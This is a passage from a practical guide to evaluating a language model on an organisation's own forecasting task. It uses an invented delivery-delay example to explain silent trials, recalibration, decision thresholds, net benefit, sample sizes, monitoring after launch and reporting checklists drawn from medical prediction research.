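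Trials of rare outcomes also have to be very large. Suppose closer monitoring of the 100 flagged patients on the invented ward prevents two of their 16 deaths. The ward's death rate would fall from 2% to 1.8%. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, even if it randomised patients individually. Readmission is about ten times as common, so a trial could detect a fall from 20% to 18% with about 6,000 in each group.

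## How to test a model on your own prediction task

Benchmarks rarely cover an organisation's own questions, so it should test a language model on those questions before relying on it. For example, an invented firm receives 500 deliveries a month. About 10% arrive late, and each late delivery stops a production line at a cost of $8,000. The firm could move a delivery to a faster carrier for $1,000, but has never done so. It wants to know whether a language model given suppliers' emails, weather reports and port news can identify the deliveries worth expediting.

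### Fix the question and choose the rivals

The firm asks whether the warehouse will scan in the complete order by 17:00 on the due date, because "Will the delivery be late?" is too vague to score. The model has to answer five working days ahead, because the faster carrier can't help after that. The due date is the one in force when the model makes its forecast, so a supplier who postpones at the last minute doesn't count as on time. An order that the firm cancels because it is overdue counts as late.

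The first baseline to compare the model with is a forecast of 10%, the base rate, for every delivery. The second is a regression on the supplier's past record, distance, order size and time of year, using only data available five days ahead. If a dispatcher already judges which deliveries are at risk, the comparison should include those judgments too.

It also helps to estimate the language model's "equivalent sample size", which *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines as the smallest number of training cases a simpler model needs to predict as well. If that number is 300 and the firm has records of 20,000 deliveries, the regression will probably predict better.

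### Record forecasts without acting on them

For four months, the firm saves every forecast with its date and shows none of them to the people who manage deliveries. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital. For six months, a model predicted length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions, and clinicians could not see the predictions.

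*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a failure that such a trial exposed. The model, which is not a language model, read ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images raised the AUROC to 0.85. A firm could have a similar problem if it tests a model on tidy archived emails but the live system receives scanned attachments.

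The firm should also run the model five times on each delivery and use the median forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of the same small-model forecaster differed by 6 percentage points on average. A difference that size can turn a 10% forecast into 16%, which could change the decision.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

If a delivery has a probability p of being late, doing nothing costs p × $8,000 on average. Expediting costs $1,000 whatever happens. Expediting is therefore cheaper when

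p × 8,000 > 1,000, or p > 12.5%.

This assumes that the faster carrier always prevents the delay. In general,

threshold = cost of acting / (loss × share of losses that acting prevents).

If the carrier prevented only three-quarters of delays, the threshold would be 1,000 / (8,000 × 0.75), or 16.7%.

The base rate of 10% is below the 12.5% threshold, so a firm that knew nothing else would expedite no deliveries. A model can save money only by finding deliveries with a risk above that threshold.

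### What an overconfident model costs

The trial produces 2,000 forecasts with known outcomes. The firm fits the recalibration formula to the first 1,000 and tests it on the later 1,000, because in real use the correction can only be based on past outcomes. It does the same with the regression. If the firm changes the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs new deliveries for another test.

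The model is overconfident that deliveries will arrive on time. The fitted correction is a = 0.5 and b = 0, the same as in the earlier example of an overconfident forecaster. The table shows the 1,000 test deliveries.

| Model's forecast | After recalibration | Deliveries | Late | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 700 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 6% | 20% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 31% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

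With the raw forecasts, the firm would expedite only the last 100 deliveries. It would not expedite the 200 with a forecast of 6%, although each of these costs $1,600 on average if left alone and $1,000 if expedited. The firm would therefore lose $600 on each of them, or $120,000 in total, because the forecasts are overconfident. Recalibration would save this money while improving the Brier score only from 0.0807 to 0.0754, so a small difference in score can matter a great deal if it comes from forecasts near the threshold.

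If a late delivery cost $4,000 instead, the threshold would be 25%. The raw and recalibrated forecasts would then lead to the same decisions, so the overconfidence would add no cost.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit to compare models by the decisions they lead to. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the formula in counts:

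net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of cases, t is the threshold, TP (true positives) is the number of flagged cases in which the event happens, and FP (false positives) is the number of flagged cases in which it doesn't. At a threshold of 12.5%, t/(1 − t) is 1/7. This ratio matches the firm's costs, because expediting a delivery saves $7,000 if it would have been late and wastes $1,000 if it would have been on time.

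| Rule | Expedited | Of these, late without action | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedite none | 0 | 0 | $800,000 | 0 |
| Expedite all | 1,000 | 100 | $1,000,000 | −0.029 |
| Language model, raw | 100 | 40 | $580,000 | 0.031 |
| Regression | 250 | 65 | $530,000 | 0.039 |
| Language model, recalibrated | 300 | 80 | $460,000 | 0.049 |

A net benefit of 0.049 is equivalent to catching 49 late deliveries in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Multiplying the net benefit by $7,000 and by the number of deliveries gives the saving over doing nothing, here $340,000. The language model beats the regression only after recalibration.

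In medicine, the threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a disease compared with doing an unnecessary procedure. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors and patients weigh these harms differently, so researchers plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. A model is worth using if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating no one across that range.

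Unlike AUROC, net benefit falls when badly calibrated probabilities lead to worse decisions. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a man with a 40% risk of cancer who hears that his risk is 4% and refuses a biopsy.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of cases depends on how much the difference between two forecasters varies from one case to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that simplifies to

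n = 7.85 × (s / gap)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference on a single case. The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus contest between bots and professionals, for example, the gap was 1.25 points and s was just over 18 points, judging by the confidence interval. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 1,650 questions, compared with about 100 for a gap of 5 points. It is best to calculate n before the trial, using the smallest gap that would change the decision, because the gap observed in a small trial may be mostly luck.

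*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a limit on how much the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores varies by chance. If their probabilities typically differ by d, the standard deviation of the difference in their average scores over n independent cases is less than d/√n. For forecasts that differ by 10 percentage points, a score difference is therefore unlikely to be chance if it exceeds 0.02 with 100 cases, or 0.01 with 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 over 64 matches and concludes that he was probably lucky.

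All of this assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. Some deliveries are hard for anyone to predict, and comparing the two scores on each delivery removes much of the variation this causes. In Miller's worked example, the comparison needs 969 questions if both models answer the same ones, but about 1,450 per model if they answer separate sets.

#### Why related cases count for less

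If a port strike delays a ship carrying 20 of the firm's deliveries, they will probably all be late. A model that foresaw the strike was right once, not 20 times. When cases come in groups of m, and the results of any two cases in a group have a correlation of r, a standard approximation is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With 1,000 deliveries on 50 ships and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/2.9, or about 345. With a correlation of 1, it would be 50.

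Standard errors can be much larger when questions are grouped than when they are independent. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the published one.

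Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate standard errors for grouped cases and how many cases you need. The sample-size tool in *evalci* is for answers that are right or wrong, so it doesn't apply directly to Brier scores or costs.

### Make the decision

In the trial, the recalibrated language model would have saved $70,000 more than the regression. Suppose the two methods disagreed on 150 deliveries. The model alone flagged 100, of which 20 were late, and the regression alone flagged 50, of which 5 were late. If deliveries were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the extra saving would run from about −$2,000 to $142,000. Accounting for the grouping by ship widens it to about −$52,000 to $192,000. Confirming a gap of this size would take about 2,150 independent deliveries, or 6,250 grouped ones, a little over a year's worth.

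Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance should not decide such a choice. If one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, a person hurrying home should take the faster one even if the difference could be chance. That advice is sound when both options are equally easy, but the language model also needs someone to maintain its prompts and data feeds. That work will certainly cost money, even if the extra saving never appears.

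Both methods clearly beat expediting nothing, even allowing for the grouping. The firm could reasonably start with the regression and record the language model's forecasts without acting on them. It should pick a random share of the deliveries the regression flags and not expedite them, because it can't tell whether an expedited delivery would otherwise have been late. Suppose the language model keeps its lead for another year and the firm switches to it.

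The trial hasn't shown that expediting prevents delays. *AI as an intervention* explains that this needs a separate test. The firm can run one by randomly choosing which flagged deliveries to expedite, then comparing how often each group arrives late. If expediting prevents fewer delays than expected, the firm has to raise the threshold.

### What changes after launch

#### The model is replaced

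Developers retire old versions of their models, and a newer version does not always forecast better. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt. The bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the one using the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, both at high reasoning settings. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to assume that an upgrade helps.

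The firm should test each new version of the model again, because it may forecast differently from the old one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method for detecting changes between models that the firm could adapt. It compares the two versions on the same inputs, compares two samples from the same version to measure ordinary variation, and sets the largest acceptable difference in advance. The firm can run a quick check on saved inputs from the first trial, but the new version's training data may cover the strikes and storms of that period. It can avoid this problem by running the new version on current deliveries for a few weeks without acting on the forecasts. The firm also has to refit the recalibration formula for the new version.

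#### The cases change

New suppliers, routes and seasons can make old forecasts misleading, so the firm can monitor the deliveries it doesn't expedite. With about 350 of these a month and a forecast risk of 3%, it expects 10 or 11 to be late. It sets an alarm at 17 late deliveries in a month, which chance alone would trigger in about 4% of months if deliveries were independent. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the alarm would have about an 84% chance of going off in the first month. If the rate rose to 4%, the chance would be only about 25%, so a small change could go unnoticed for months.

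*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* raises the same problem for hospitals, where a decline in a model's performance can be detected only after errors accumulate, and each error may mean that a patient received the wrong care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found limited direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

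#### Acting changes the outcomes

The firm now expedites about 300 of every 1,000 deliveries, and their average forecast risk of being late is 27%. If expediting always works, none of them is late, and the records make the model look far too pessimistic. Recalibrating or retraining the model on those records would make it stop flagging such deliveries. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the same problem with hospital records.

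Acting on a forecast can also make it come true, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. If doctors withhold treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate.

The usual remedy is a hold-out set. In a hospital, this is a random group of patients for whom the model calculates no risk score, so it can't influence their care. The firm only needs to hold out flagged deliveries, since it doesn't intervene in the others. It flags 150 a month, and not expediting a random 10% of them would cost about $17,000 a month in delays it could have prevented. When the firm retrains the model, it should count each held-out delivery ten times, so that it also represents nine flagged deliveries that the firm expedited.

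A firm can decide whether what it learns from a hold-out set is worth forgoing the model's score for those cases. A hospital faces a harder choice, because patients in the hold-out set lose any benefit of the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes ways to calculate the best size for the set. It recommends erring towards a larger one, because a set that is too small can do more harm than one that is too large by the same amount. It also advises planning a model's updates before putting it into use.

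### Use reporting standards as a checklist

Two medical guidelines list what a prediction study should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for prediction models of any kind. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 and covers tasks that include forecasting medical outcomes. Most of the items apply just as well to business predictions.

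| Item | Guideline | In the delivery trial |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time horizon | TRIPOD+AI | Complete order not scanned in by 17:00 on the due date; forecast five working days ahead |
| Reason for the sample size | TRIPOD+AI | Number of deliveries needed to detect a saving that would change the decision |
| Model name, version and last training date | TRIPOD-LLM | Recorded for every forecast |
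| Prompts, settings and date of use | TRIPOD-LLM | Saved with each of the five runs |
| Reason for the threshold | Both | $1,000 / $8,000 = 12.5% |
| Recalibration | TRIPOD+AI | a = 0.5, b = 0, from the first 1,000 deliveries |
| Results with confidence intervals | TRIPOD+AI | $70,000 saved compared with the regression (−$52,000 to $192,000) |

The checklist items specific to language models are easy to neglect. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of the prompts and how researchers had set up the model. Without those details, nobody can repeat the test when the model's version changes.

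Collins and colleagues state that their checklist does not measure a study's quality, so a bad trial can still have a complete report. Silent trials also have no formal standard. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples, few of which reported checking the model's output against what had happened in the clinic.

A firm that forecasts deliveries can skip the items on ethics committees and patient involvement. If it forecasts which employees will resign or which customers will default, it should keep the items on fairness and report accuracy separately for different groups of people.
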